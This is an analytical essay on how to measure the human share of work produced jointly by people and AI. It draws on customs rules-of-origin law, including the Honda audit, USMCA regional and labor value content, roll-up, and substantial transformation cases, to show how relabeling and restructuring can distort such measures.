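# Measuring the human share of work when AI and people jointly produce output

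## What a human share is, and two ways to move it without changing the work

The human share of a piece of work is the part credited to people, under a given measure, when people and AI systems have produced it together. "Joint output" means any such work, such as a news article, a computer program, a research finding or a market report. AI systems now draft, code and analyze alongside the people who sign the result, and publishers, courts, governments and economists want to know how much of it was human. They have no common unit. Some count hours, money, words or tasks, while others only check whether a person carried out a particular step.

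A similar problem arose earlier in trade law. When workers in one country weave cotton from another and workers in a third cut and sew the cloth into a shirt, a customs officer must still assign the shirt one country of origin, because the import duty depends on it. Governments devised tests for this, and firms have long looked for ways around them. The firms' efforts help show how a measure of the human share can go wrong.

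### Who wants the number

Sellers of creative work want to measure the human share for labels. PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026) cites a BBC News count of at least eight schemes offering labels such as "Proudly Human", with competing definitions. In November 2026 Press Gazette, a publication about the news business, began checking its articles and images for signs of AI before publication. *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the publisher believes it is the first news outlet to be independently verified as "human made". The certificate comes from a joint venture between Press Gazette and a company called Flip-Pay, so the verifier has ties to the outlet it certifies.

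A yes-or-no label for human work often depends on whether the human share passes a threshold. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* (2023) describes Authortegrity, a planned certificate for books that set its threshold at 50% human-created content. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, allows only a trivial amount of AI text under its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. A book with 60% human text would meet the first standard but fall far short of the second. Copyright offices and courts face a related question, since the law protects only what a person has authored.

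Analysts at the advisory firm Gartner predict that by 2032 at least 30% of the world's top economies will have certified "human quotas", legal minimums for human involvement in work. According to HRreview's *Ania Krasniewska on Human Quotas*, Gartner's Krasniewska expects that businesses may have to prove compliance, with new audit trails and disclosures. A public buyer who pays a consultancy by the hour also has reason to check whether people worked those hours.

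Trade policy could also need to distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them. In *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, Chen (2025) proposes that the World Trade Organization (WTO) let its member governments treat the two differently, with tighter limits on subsidies for AI that replaces workers. Someone would then have to classify AI systems, and every firm with a subsidy at stake would have a reason to describe its system as an assistant.

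Economists want a share to see whether output still depends on labor. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators that the lab updates monthly, includes the share of income that goes to capital (machines, software, buildings) instead of workers. If AI did nearly all the work, that share would approach 100%.

The last use is oversight of AI research itself. AI companies increasingly use their own systems to build the next ones, and in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics for tracking this. They think policymakers may have to decide whether to mandate minimum levels of human involvement. Their proposed measures of the extent of automation include how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and computing costs as a percentage of all research spending. A company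 could look heavily automated on one of these measures and barely automated on another.

### One job, three shares

Suppose an analyst works on a market report for 6 hours at $60 an hour. An AI system runs for 2 hours on the same report at a cost of $40 and writes 90% of the words in the final text. The human share is 75% of the hours (6 of 8), 90% of the cost ($360 of $400), and 10% of the words.

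All three figures are correct. A firm bidding for work under a human quota will quote the 90%, and a journalist writing about the decline of human prose will quote the 10%. A human share means very little unless the person reporting it says what it is a share of. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Rules of Origin*, a government that uses a percentage to decide where a product comes from must likewise state how the percentage is calculated.

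Even when the human share is measured in hours, it depends on how the AI system's hours are counted. If people work 6 hours and one copy of the AI system works 2, the human share is 75%. If the firm instead runs four copies side by side for half an hour each, the share stays at 75% when machine time is counted but rises to 92% when elapsed time is counted, although the AI system does the same amount of work.

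### Relabeling and restructuring

Now the firm stops running the AI system itself and buys the same draft from a contractor for $200. Its bookkeeper enters the invoice under professional services, which the firm's reports treat as human work. The analyst still works 6 hours, and the finished report is identical.

| Human share of | Before | After, from the firm's own records |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 75% | 100% |
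| Cost | 90% | 100% |
| Direct suppliers (analyst and source of the draft) | 50% | 100% |
| Words | 10% | 10% |

Only the word count remains reliable, and only while someone still knows which words the AI system wrote. The contractor has no particular reason to volunteer that information.

The firm both relabeled and restructured the work. Relabeling changes how work is described, classified or recorded, but not the work itself, as with the entry under professional services. Restructuring changes who formally does the work, in what order or in how many pieces, but not what people contribute. The firm did this by buying the draft through a contractor and by splitting the AI run into four.

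If the firm keeps running the AI system itself but files the $40 bill under "research services", the human share of cost rises from 90% to 100%. If it instead buys from the contractor and honestly records the purchase as a $200 AI draft, people account for $360 out of $560, and the share falls to 64% because the contractor's markup is counted as extra machine work.

Relabeling can happen in a definition as well as in a ledger. The Authors Guild's certificate originally exempted AI use for "brainstorming" and "outlining". Authors objected, and the Guild conceded that a detailed AI outline could qualify under those terms while replacing much of the human creativity the certificate was meant to attest. It removed both words. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program*, which carries the same name and credits the Guild's work, still lists both as acceptable uses.

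Long before generative AI, American manufacturers restructured on a large scale by hiring many workers through temporary help agencies. They typically worked in the client's plant next to its own employees, but official statistics counted them in the temporary help industry because the agencies were their legal employers. Dey, Houseman and Polivka (2012), in *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Staffing Services*, estimated that counting these workers in manufacturing would have raised manufacturing employment by 9.2% in 2006, against 2.3% in 1989.

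Official output per worker is the factories' total output divided by the number of direct employees alone. If an agency worker counts the same as a direct hire, this makes the 2006 figure too high by a factor of about 1.092 and the 1989 figure by about 1.023. The ratio of these factors is about 1.067, so nearly 7% growth in measured output per worker between those years came from how workers were employed rather than from changes in production. This is a rough estimate, but its direction agrees with the economists' conclusion. In *Manufacturers’ Outsourcing to Temporary Help Services*, Dey, Houseman and Polivka later extended the estimates to 2015 and found that, on net, official statistics had also inflated manufacturing productivity growth since 2007.

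One remedy is the "network-adjusted" capital share, one of the Stanford lab's indicators. It measures how much of each dollar a buyer spends on a good ends up as payment to capital instead of labor, counting every supplier down the chain. This defeats the simplest version of the contractor trick because it doesn't stop at the first invoice, but it doesn't restore the original share. Say the contractor paid $40 to run the AI system and kept $160. If the $160 is wages for the person who forwarded the file, people now receive $520 of $560, or 93%. If it is profit, they receive 64%. (A full trace would also split the $40, since part of it pays engineers at the AI company.) Tracing shows who received the firm's money, including the extra $160 it now pays, but not who did the work.

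### The invariance test

These examples suggest that a sound measure of the human share should change when people do more or less of the work, but not when the same work is relabeled or restructured.

A measure of the human share should stay the same when work is only relabeled and change when the work itself changes. A measure that returned 50% for every report would meet the first requirement but be useless. Total human hours can also miss real changes. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift researchers' time from writing and debugging code to prompting AI systems and reviewing their output. A researcher who works 45 hours a week before and after that shift has a very different job afterward, but the total is the same. Breaking the hours down by activity shows the change, but someone must then decide which category an hour with a coding agent belongs in, so relabeling can affect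 the measure again. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might define task categories differently and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest outside corroboration, or having external organizations collect the data under standardized protocols.

Price changes can also move the human share. If the AI run in the analyst's case costs $4 next year instead of $40, the human share of cost rises from 90% to 99% even though the work is the same. Chan and colleagues raise the same problem about computing costs as a share of research spending. That share can rise because a company automated its research, chose a bigger training run, or faced higher chip prices.

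The test requires a measure to stay the same when what people contribute stays the same. One objection is that this is circular, because applying the test requires already knowing what people contribute, which is what the measure is supposed to find out. The objection has some force, but the test only requires recognizing that two contributions are equal, not measuring either one. Someone can see that two sticks are equally long by laying them side by side, without a ruler. Similarly, nobody needs a theory of human contribution to see that the analyst did the same work in both versions of the story, with the same six hours, the same draft and the same final text. The test relies on pairs of cases as clear as that one. It gives no verdict when it isn't clear whether people contributed the same, which will be true of many real workplaces.

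Passing the test doesn't make a measure the right one to use. Hours and words could both pass, if someone recorded them well enough, and still give human shares 65 percentage points apart. The test also doesn't determine how to divide a result that neither the person nor the AI system could have produced alone.

### Evasion and real reorganization

Sometimes a change of supplier does change how much work people do. Suppose the contractor employs an editor who spends five hours checking the AI draft against its sources before sending it on. People have now put 11 hours into the report instead of 6, so a measure of the human share should change. Yet the firm receives the same $200 invoice for professional services whether the contractor edits the draft or merely passes it on, so no measure built from invoices can distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart requires evidence of how the draft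 was produced, such as authenticated logs or a revision history. This provenance record is often harder to get than the finished text.

Whether a change counts as evasion should depend on whether people did more, less or the same work, not on whether the firm made it to improve the number. Manufacturers used agencies to fill core production jobs and to adjust their workforce in recessions, and this made the productivity statistic wrong whether or not anyone wanted to flatter it. Motive matters later, when a regulator is deciding whether to punish someone.

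Most reorganizations will combine real changes in the work with changes that leave the work the same. A firm that moves to a contractor may also cut its analyst's time from 6 hours to 3, because the contractor's drafts need less repair. If the AI system still runs for 2 hours, that cut should lower the human share of hours from 75% to 60%. The change of supplier alone should not change the share. If the firm publishes only the before and after figures, readers cannot separate the two effects.

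### Why customs law is a useful record

*Rules of Origin* (2016), a set of teaching materials on trade law, defines rules of origin as "the criteria needed to determine the national source of a product". Duties and import restrictions often depend on a product's origin. The World Customs Organization's *Overview and challenges* lists further uses of the rules in anti-dumping duties, quotas, origin marks on products, government procurement and trade statistics. The last three closely resemble uses of a human share.

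Modern origin rules use three kinds of test. A value-content test requires a minimum percentage of a product's value or cost to arise in the country or region. A tariff-shift test requires processing there to move the product into a different heading of the customs classification, the numbered list customs officers use to categorize traded goods. A process test requires a named operation, such as weaving or a chemical reaction, to take place there.

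Each has a rough equivalent for AI work. One can add up what people cost, ask whether human work turned the AI system's output into something of a different kind, or require that a person perform a particular step. This comparison is inferred from the structure of the rules and does not appear in customs law itself. It also has limits, because an origin rule usually has to assign goods to one country, whereas a human share is a matter of degree, and customs officers have physical goods they can inspect.

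The tests in customs law have been under pressure for more than a century because money depends on the results. In 1908 the US Supreme Court decided whether a brewer's treatment of imported corks had turned them into a new article. A refund of import duty depended on the answer. Importers have since had reason to describe their goods, or arrange their factories, in whatever way lowers the bill, and governments have written rules in response. The product rules for trade between Australia and New Zealand, published by New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, include a line that is close to a definition of relabeling. It specifies that reclassifying a good without processing it is not enough by itself to confer origin.

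Measures of the human share have been exposed to manipulation for only a few years, and so far little money has depended on most of them. That may change quickly if labels based on them start to help sell products. Cynthia Zhu, co-founder of the music technology company HeartMuLa, argues in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) that an unaudited label becomes less trustworthy as it becomes more valuable, because a valuable label is worth faking. She contrasts this with "Made in Italy", which is backed by customs law and a fraud squad.

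## Value content in North American car rules

The value-content test is the closest of the three kinds of origin test to a human share of cost. North American carmakers have faced one since 1989, when the United States and Canada agreed to let a car cross their border duty-free if at least half its value came from the two countries. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which added Mexico in 1994, set the minimum for cars at 62.5%. Its successor, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), took effect in July 2020 and raised the minimum in stages to 75%. Trade lawyers call a car or part that passes its test "originating".

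### The formula

For a car under USMCA, the calculation is:

regional value content = (net cost − value of non-originating materials) ÷ net cost

To calculate net cost, the producer starts with total cost, including materials, labor and overheads, and subtracts sales promotion, marketing, after-sales service, royalties, shipping, packing, and interest above a permitted rate. Profit is excluded because it isn't a cost. Non-originating materials are all parts and materials that don't qualify as originating, including those of undetermined origin, and their total value is used in the calculation of value content. The three governments agreed on common regulations for the details, which appear in Canada as the Government of Canada's *CUSMA Rules of Origin Regulations* (2020). CUSMA is the Canadian name for the pact.

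The carmaker never has to prove that its own labor or electricity is North American, because whatever is left after it subtracts the foreign materials counts as regional. The 90% human share of cost in the market-report example is calculated the same way, with $400 as the total and the $40 AI run in place of foreign materials. The result depends heavily on the deductions. If accountants took royalties out of the total, as they do for cars, and the analyst's firm booked its AI license fee as a royalty, the human share would be 100%. The rule that counts materials of unknown origin as foreign is a better idea to borrow, because it would attribute text of unknown authorship to the AI system until someone showed otherwise.

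### The Honda audit

The first audit under the 1989 car rule covered Honda Civics built in Alliston, Ontario, and shipped to the United States between January 1989 and March 1990. At the time, the value of originating materials plus the "direct cost of processing" had to reach 50% of a car's value. Honda put the North American share at about 69%. In March 1992 the US Customs Service announced that the cars had failed. It wouldn't give a figure, but a Honda spokesman said it was 46%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *90,000 Hondas Face U.S. Duty*. At an earlier hearing, the Senate Finance Committee's *Enforcing Rules of Origin Requirements Under the United States-Canada Free Trade Agreement* (1991), Senator Donald Riegle cited a newspaper report that Customs had put the share at 38%.

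At only 2.5%, the duty came to about $16.5 million on some 90,000 cars, or a little over $180 each. Dufey and Ryan's teaching case on the dispute, *NAFTA*, gives $18.6 million on 91,506 cars.

The dispute centered on the engine, which Honda made in Anna, Ohio. Honda argued that the engine's actual North American content should count toward the car's. Customs replied that the agreement required all or nothing, as Cantin and Lowenfeld explain in *Rules of Origin, the Canada-U.S. FTA, and the Honda Case* (1993). An engine counted in full if its North American content reached 50%, and as zero otherwise. If an engine makes up a quarter of a car's value, a drop in the engine's North American content from 50% to 49% therefore lowers the car's by 25 percentage points.

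Whether a part reached 50% depended on which costs were "direct". Customs refused to count indirect costs even where a company could reasonably allocate them to production. Honda lost its claims for technical help at its American plant, mostly training by engineers from its Japanese parent, and for the royalties that the American subsidiary paid to that parent. Cantin and Lowenfeld, who are critical of Customs overall, concede that officials might well question both items. The training took place in America, but the trainers worked for the Japanese parent, and "North American" could reasonably refer to either the place or the employer.

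Customs also had to value parts that carmakers made for themselves. The statute valued originating materials at the "price paid" for them, and a company pays no price for its own parts. The U.S. Customs Service's *HQ 000131* (1991), a ruling that came out of a car audit, let a company claim such a part as originating, but only at the price it had paid for the foreign materials inside. The company could still claim its domestic steel separately. Customs admitted that the result might look incongruous, and Cantin and Lowenfeld wrote that they could not understand it. If the company had bought the same qualifying part from an independent supplier, the whole price would have counted, including the supplier's overheads and profit. A car's regional share could therefore depend on whether the carmaker owned the workshop that made the part.

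The published rulings concern how to classify costs, and differences in classification are enough to explain a large gap between two honest calculations for the same cars. For cars, NAFTA's negotiators replaced "direct cost" with net cost, which has a longer and clearer list of excluded costs.

### Roll-up

Roll-up means treating a part that passes its own origin test as wholly originating once it goes into something larger, so any foreign content inside the part no longer counts as foreign.

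Suppose a car has a net cost of $30,000. One core part is worth $12,000 and contains $2,880 of foreign materials, so it scores 76% and passes a 75% test of its own. The rest of the car contains another $6,000 of foreign materials. Without roll-up, the foreign total is $8,880, so the car scores 70.4% and fails. With roll-up, only the $6,000 counts as foreign, so the car scores 80% and passes.

The score also depends on where a component joins the car. Suppose that $160 of the other foreign content is a pump, which workers fit on the final assembly line. If they fit it to the core part in that part's plant, the part is worth $12,160 with $3,040 of foreign content. The part is then exactly 75% North American, so none of its foreign content counts as foreign, including the pump, and the car's score rises from 80% to 80.5%. This is pure restructuring, since the finished car is identical, and a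 real supply chain has thousands of components to arrange.

In theory a company can repeat the trick at each stage of production. GAO's *International Trade*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how Customs' lawyers tried to stop this in the Honda case. They held that North American parts at one stage could not be used to qualify more foreign parts at the next, which explains their strange ruling on parts a company makes for itself.

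General Motors, Ford and Chrysler wanted a more thorough fix. They thought Toyota and Honda were abusing roll-up in their new North American plants, according to Johnson's *How the US Lost the Fight Over Automotive Rules of Origin*, and they insisted that NAFTA trace materials back to the point of import. Tracing gives the same result however many stages or suppliers a material passes through, so it avoids the pump problem. But NAFTA's negotiators traced only the parts they had listed in the early 1990s and counted everything else as North American, wherever it came from. The US Trade Representative's *Report to Congress on the Operation of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) says this made the rule increasingly obsolete, because new technology filled cars with parts that weren't on the list. A measure of the human share based on a fixed list of AI tools would probably become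 obsolete in the same way, and faster.

Another American law uses roll-up for the content label on new cars. Under the rule, published on the US government's govinfo site, a part from an outside supplier counts as 100% US/Canadian if at least 70% of its value is US/Canadian, and as zero otherwise. If the carmaker wholly owns the supplier, the part's actual percentage is used. A $1,000 part with $700 of US/Canadian content therefore adds $700 to the label's total if the carmaker wholly owns the supplier, and $1,000 if it comes from an outside supplier.

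### The core-parts dispute

Under USMCA, seven core parts of a car must themselves originate in the region: the engine, transmission, body and chassis, axle, suspension, steering and the advanced battery, if the car has one. Negotiators gave carmakers easier ways to meet this requirement, such as treating all the core parts as a single part.

Suppose the $12,000 core part consists of an $8,000 engine with $1,200 of foreign content and a $4,000 transmission with $1,680. The engine has 85% regional content. The transmission has 58% and would fail alone, but together they have 76%, which meets the core-parts requirement. The three governments disagreed about whether the transmission's foreign content is then left out of the calculation for the whole car.

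Mexico and Canada argued that once a part met the core-parts requirement, it was originating, and the treaty's ordinary roll-up clause applied to it. That gives the car 80%. The United States argued that the easier methods served only the core-parts requirement, and that the calculation for the whole car was a separate test with its own rules. On that reading, at least the transmission's $1,680 counts as non-originating, and the car scores at most 74.4%. According to USTR's *U.S. Closing Statement* (2022), Canada agreed that the two requirements were separate but thought the results of the easier methods could still carry over to the whole-car calculation.

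Mexico asked for a dispute panel in January 2022, and Canada joined a week later. The panel ruled against the United States in a report published in January 2023. According to Mondaq's *Let Them Roll*, a law firm's summary, the panel held that "originating" has one meaning throughout the agreement unless the text changes it. Nothing in the text created a second kind of originating part that counted for one test but not the other.

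This seems right as a reading of the treaty, but the American complaint was about the effect on sourcing. USTR says that data from the panel proceedings suggest the Mexican and Canadian reading could mean 10 to 20% less North American content per vehicle. Some of the data are confidential figures from carmakers, so outsiders can't check the estimate, but the arithmetic above shows that such an effect is plausible. The panel's decision about the word "originating" doesn't make 80% a better description of the car than 70.4%.

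The United States lost the panel case and did not comply. Three and a half years later, in July 2026, the governments still had no agreement. American and Canadian carmakers' associations asked for a resolution with enough notice but did not recommend which reading to adopt. International carmakers urged Washington to accept the panel's reading. In its July 2026 report, USTR promised to take up the car rules in the treaty's first joint review, which was due that month. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that the review left the pact in force until 2036 but did not renew it. The US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, is studying the car rules again and will report by July 2027, according to Claims Journal's *US Trade Commission Launches Review of USMCA Automotive Rules of Origin* (2026).

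### Prices inside a company

A transfer price is what one arm of a company charges another. Because the company sets it, a value test that uses these prices gives the company some control over its own result.

NAFTA had two formulas for many goods, one based on net cost and the other, "transaction value", based on selling price. The transaction value threshold was higher to make up for the profit in the price. For one class of goods, the NAFTA text published by the USMCA Secretariat sets the thresholds at 60% on transaction value and 50% on net cost. Say a product in that class has a net cost of $100 and contains $52 of foreign materials. It scores 48% on net cost and fails. At a selling price of $110, it scores 53% on transaction value and also fails. If the producer sells it to its own sales subsidiary for $130, it scores exactly 60% on transaction value and passes.

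The US statute that implemented NAFTA, in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), required producers to calculate value content by the net cost method when sales to related companies exceeded 85% of their sales of such goods. It always required this method for motor vehicles.

The net cost method leaves out the car's selling price but still depends on the prices of its inputs. Suppose the car that scores 70.4% without roll-up gets its $6,000 of other foreign parts from the carmaker's parent abroad. If the parent cuts its invoice to $4,160, foreign content falls to $7,040, net cost falls to $28,160, and the car scores 75%. Customs officials can reject a price influenced by the relationship between the companies, and the parent's own tax authority has reason to object to profit leaving the country. Those checks help, but they need an outside price for comparison, and many specialized parts don't have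 one.

An unreleased model that an AI company uses for its own research has no market price. Chan and colleagues propose measuring computing costs as a share of research spending, but by the same reasoning, that share would depend partly on what the company decides to charge itself.

### Labor value content

USMCA also contains a rule that looks, from its name, like a direct measure of human work. Under the labor value content rule, at least 40% of a passenger car's value, or 45% of a truck's, must come from North American plants that pay production workers an average base wage of at least $16 an hour. No other US trade agreement has anything like it. The carmaker adds up three items:

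| Item | What counts | Passenger car |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and manufacturing | Parts from plants that pay the wage, plus labor costs in an assembly plant that pays it | At least 25 points |
| Technology credit | Wages for research and information technology, as a percentage of production wages in North America | Up to 10 points |
| Assembly credit | A large enough engine, transmission or battery plant that pays the wage, or a long-term contract with one | 5 points |

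A carmaker with both credits in full needs only the 25 points from materials and manufacturing. The minimum there is 30 points for trucks.

The labor value content rule is a poor measure of how much of a car's value comes from labor. If a parts plant pays the required wage, the full value of its parts counts, including the steel, the machines and the profit. The plant qualifies whether it has a thousand workers or ten workers and a thousand robots.

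Automation can even raise the score. For example, a parts plant with 100 workers on equal hours, 60 paid $14 an hour and 40 paid $18, has an average wage of $15.60, so none of its output counts. If the owner replaces 20 of the $14 workers with robots, the average rises to $16 and all the output counts, although people now do a fifth less of the work. Similarly, a carmaker that pays $80 million a year for research staff and $1 billion in production wages earns 8 points of technology credit. If robots cut production wages to $800 million, the credit rises to the maximum of 10 points without any new research.

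These are constructed cases, and the negotiators wanted higher-paying jobs and less of an advantage for low-wage plants, not a measure of automation. A plant that raises pay from $15.60 to $16 does what they hoped. But a government that wanted a minimum human share of AI-assisted work could easily copy this design by certifying each supplier that meets some standard of human employment and giving full credit for whatever that supplier sells. It would then be measuring suppliers' employment practices, and a certified supplier could hand most of its work to AI systems and keep its full credit.

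Another problem is that the $16 wage threshold is not adjusted for inflation. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers' pay, testified that the threshold had already lost 7% of its real value, that it was at or near a poverty wage in most of the United States, and that the rule covers less than half of a vehicle's content. As wages rise everywhere, plants will qualify without doing anything differently.

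### Who complies, and who pays instead

EPI also objected that carmakers certify their own compliance, which is broadly true, though the government does some checking. USTR reports that the customs and labor agencies reviewed 219 labor value certifications for omissions and errors between December 2020 and December 2025. The agencies completed their first two full labor value audits in 2025, five years after the rule took effect, and both companies passed. Two more audits were under way in mid-2026. Carmakers have had to include the calculation itself in their certifications only since May 2025.

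Two passes out of two is mildly encouraging but provides almost no evidence about the other companies. Customs officials checked 961 claims on car parts and used vehicles between 2021 and 2025, and 24% failed. Some failed because the regional content was too low, but others failed because the importer lacked documents or never replied, so the failure rate doesn't measure cheating.

The paperwork adds costs. Carmakers complain that the deadlines force them to do some calculations twice. Parts makers have to collect certificates from their own suppliers, and the small ones often have no trade-compliance staff. MEMA, the parts makers' association, told USTR that one member had hired more administrative staff to handle an estimated 25% increase in compliance issues.

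Instead of complying with the rules, a company can pay the ordinary tariff, which is 2.5% on cars, or $750 on a $30,000 car. This makes sense whenever compliance would cost more, and some companies apparently did it. The share of vehicle imports from Canada and Mexico that claimed duty-free treatment fell from 99.5% in 2019, the last full year of NAFTA, to 91.8% in 2023. For parts it fell from 73.4% to 62%. Importers that don't claim duty-free treatment haven't necessarily failed to meet the rules, since some parts, such as seat parts, are duty-free anyway.

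In April 2025 the United States put an extra 25% tariff on imported cars. For cars that qualify under USMCA, importers can apply to pay it only on the non-US content. A $30,000 car with half its content from the United States would owe $3,750 in total duty if it qualified and $8,250 if it didn't. Car parts that qualify are exempt for now. In 2025 the share of imports claiming the USMCA preference went back up, to 94.7% for vehicles and 70.9% for parts. USTR attributes the rise in parts to the new tariff, but also notes that the Census Bureau changed how it counts claims that year, which may account for some of the increase.

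The new tariff gives companies less reason to manipulate their content figures than a threshold does. Under the 75% rule, a few dollars of foreign content can decide whether a car qualifies at all, so a company near the line has a strong reason to rearrange its records. When the tax falls on the non-US content itself, another $240 of that content adds $60 in tax. Companies still gain from underpricing foreign parts, but a few dollars of content can't change the tax by thousands. If a government ever taxed or subsidized work by its human share, a sliding scale would have the same advantage over a 50% cutoff.

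### The case for value tests

Governments have good reasons to keep using value tests despite these problems. The same test can apply to very different products. NAFTA's statute used one net-cost formula for cars, shoes and word processors, so nobody had to define what counts as making each of them. The tests are also numerical, so negotiators can compromise on a figure, phase it in over several years and raise it later, as they did with the 75%. Tests based only on whether processing has changed a product enough leave officials more room for subjective judgment.

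Most important, someone can audit value-content figures. Honda and Customs disagreed by 23 points, but they could identify the engine, royalties and training costs in dispute because Honda had records of each. An importer could then appeal on those points, and negotiators could rewrite the definitions that had caused the disagreement. It's hard to imagine an equally specific dispute over a label that reads only "made mostly by people".

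Value tests also seem to change where companies make things. USTR reports that carmakers and parts makers surveyed by the International Trade Commission attributed 82.4% of their sourcing changes since 2018 entirely to the new rules. Most of those changes moved purchases from South Korea or Japan to North America. Using a model, the commission estimates that the car rules added about 5,400 jobs in US parts production between 2020 and 2024 and eliminated about 300 in vehicle production. The effect on the whole economy was negligible. These estimates cover all the car rules together, so they don't isolate the effect of the wage rule.

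However, Customs told the trade commission in 1991 that the first version of the rule, a 50% test, had caused "the most difficult problems" in administering the agreement with Canada, according to GAO. One company passed up about $1 million in tariff savings on a single product because tracking its hundreds of ingredients would have cost too much. The Treasury official who developed the rules thought the percentage test was behind nearly all major origin disputes, and wanted to simplify it drastically or abolish it.

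Auditors can check a percentage only against a definition, and even official reports can use definitions inconsistently. To show that American content in Mexican-built vehicles is falling, USTR cites industry estimates of more than 60% in 2017 and 35% in 2024. Its report describes the 2017 estimate as a share of the vehicles' parts and the 2024 estimate as a share of their content, so some of the drop may come from the change of base. USTR's own calculation, which counts the value added in each country, shows the US share of transport equipment from Mexico falling from 23.1% to 18.3% over the same years, a drop of about 5 points instead of 25.

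## Tariff headings and the last substantial transformation

For most imports, American customs officers still use substantial transformation, a standard older than the percentage tests in trade agreements. It assigns a product's origin to the last country where work turned it into a new and different article. An officer or judge decides whether that happened by comparing what went into the factory with what came out, without measuring how much work the change took.

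### Still a cork

The standard goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1908 decision in *Anheuser-Busch Brewing Ass'n v. United States*. Anheuser-Busch had imported corks from Spain, used them to bottle beer for export, and sued for a refund of $27,000 in duty. The law refunded duty only on imported materials that a company had used to manufacture something in the United States, so the brewer argued that its treatment of the corks was manufacturing.

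Workers sorted and branded the corks, and an air fan removed the dust, bugs and worms. Skilled workers then washed and steamed them and dipped them in glycerin and alcohol, in secret proportions, so that the beer wouldn't taste of cork or lose its gas. The process took one to three days, and the brewer couldn't safely export beer without it. The Court nevertheless refused the refund, because a treated cork "is still a cork" and manufacturing requires that a new and different article emerge, "having a distinctive name, character, or use".

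The ruling was about the word "manufacture", and later courts borrowed its phrase "name, character, or use" to determine origin. The summary printed above the opinion has "and" instead of "or", which would be much harder to satisfy. Courts have kept the "or", but they give a change of name the least weight of the three.

An editor who spends three days preparing an AI draft for print is in the brewer's position. The editing may be skilled, and the draft may be unpublishable without it, but under this standard the editing does not count unless it turns the draft into something else.

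### A flashlight assembled in Vermont

In *Energizer Battery, Inc. v. United States* (2016), Judge Mark Barnett of the U.S. Court of International Trade had to decide whether a military flashlight counted as American under federal procurement rules. Nearly all of its roughly 50 parts came from China. Workers in Vermont assembled, tested and boxed each flashlight in about seven minutes. The flashlight cost $23.55, and Energizer attributed 45% of that to production in the United States.

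Barnett went through the 1908 phrase one word at a time. The flashlight's parts had not changed in character, since both sides agreed that none of them changed shape or material in Vermont. Their names had not changed either. Energizer pointed out that nobody calls a lens ring a flashlight, but Barnett replied that a lens ring is still a lens ring after it is fitted into a flashlight. Their use had not changed, because the Chinese factory had made almost every part for this flashlight and had even cut the wires to length.

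The remaining question was how complex the work was. Barnett watched a video of the assembly and noted that 19 of the parts were screws, washers or nuts. He concluded that this was simple screwdriver work and that the flashlight was Chinese. He gave the 45% figure little weight because he did not think seven minutes of labor should decide the matter, whatever it cost.

The reasoning about names and uses is too broad, because the parts of any custom-designed machine have a fixed purpose before assembly and usually keep their names afterward. A wing is still called a wing after workers attach it to an airliner. According to the law firm Barnes Richardson, the live dispute after *Energizer* is whether to look for the change in each component or in the product as a whole. A judge who compared a crate of parts with a working flashlight could easily have found a new name and use.

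Barnett's survey of earlier cases shows how hard it is to predict these rulings:

| Work done in the last country | New article? |
|---|---|
| Cutting marked cloth and sewing it into pillowcases | Yes |
| Assembling a cordless phone from 275 parts | Yes |
| Finishing, upholstering and gluing together chair parts | Yes |
| Galvanizing steel sheet | Yes |
| Heat-treating, electroplating and assembling hand tools | No |
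| Attaching soles to finished shoe uppers | No |
| Fastening handles to pans | No |

Each result is defensible, but it would be hard to predict them all from the phrase "name, character, or use". There is no minimum number of parts or minutes. Judges disagree about whether to consider the value the work adds. The judge in the hand-tool case refused to, because two importers could then do the same work, charge different prices and get different origins. The market-report example had the same weakness, since the human share of cost changed with the price of the AI run.

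Counting parts is no better, since Energizer's two lists gave 55 and 36 different parts, largely because one list broke a preassembled piece into its components. Customs had also based its answer on which part gave the flashlight its "essential character", an approach Barnett declined to adopt. *In Search of Substantial Transformation* (O'Rourke, 2019), written for a conference of the same court, samples the cases.

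### Replacing judgment with a lookup

The tariff-shift test removes most of this discretion. It relies on the Harmonized System, the customs classification that the World Customs Organization maintains and nearly every trading country uses. The first two digits of a code give the chapter, the first four the heading, and all six the subheading. Under a typical rule, a product originates in a country if every foreign material used to make it there has a different heading from the product itself. Wheat is in heading 1001, flour in 1101 and bread in 1905, so bread baked from imported flour passes the test.

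An official needs only the tariff codes of the materials and the finished product to determine the country of origin. The official does not have to allocate overheads, question transfer prices or hold a hearing about the name of a lens ring. Importers can work out the origin before they ship.

Governments built the list to collect duties and count trade, so they split headings where they wanted different rates or separate statistics, which may not be where the work is. Medicines in bulk are in heading 3003, and the same medicines in measured doses or retail packs are in 3004, so a company that imports a finished medicine in drums and packs it for pharmacies changes the medicine's heading. Cutting and polishing a rough diamond, by contrast, takes great skill and can multiply its price, but doesn't change its heading, because 7102 covers diamonds "whether or not worked".

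Even for assembly, whether the heading changes depends on the product. Bicycles are in heading 8712 and most of their parts are in 8714, so assembling a bicycle changes the heading. Flashlights share heading 8513 with parts made specially for them, so assembling a flashlight mostly doesn't. The bicycle result can also depend on shipping. If the parts arrive as a complete kit, the system's general rules already classify the kit as a bicycle, so assembling it doesn't change the heading. If the same parts arrive in separate shipments, customs will generally classify them as parts, and assembling them changes the heading.

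One way governments have patched the test is by writing exceptions for individual products. A rule for packaged medicines can accept a change from any heading except 3003, and a rule for diamonds can accept a change of subheading, since rough and worked gemstones have different six-digit codes. These exceptions are why the product rules in a trade agreement can run to hundreds of pages.

The other fix is a list of minimal operations that never confer origin, even if they change the tariff code. European agreements commonly list washing, sorting, bottling, labeling, simple mixing and simple assembly. NAFTA excluded mere dilution with water. The Australia–New Zealand rule that reclassification alone does not confer origin serves the same purpose.

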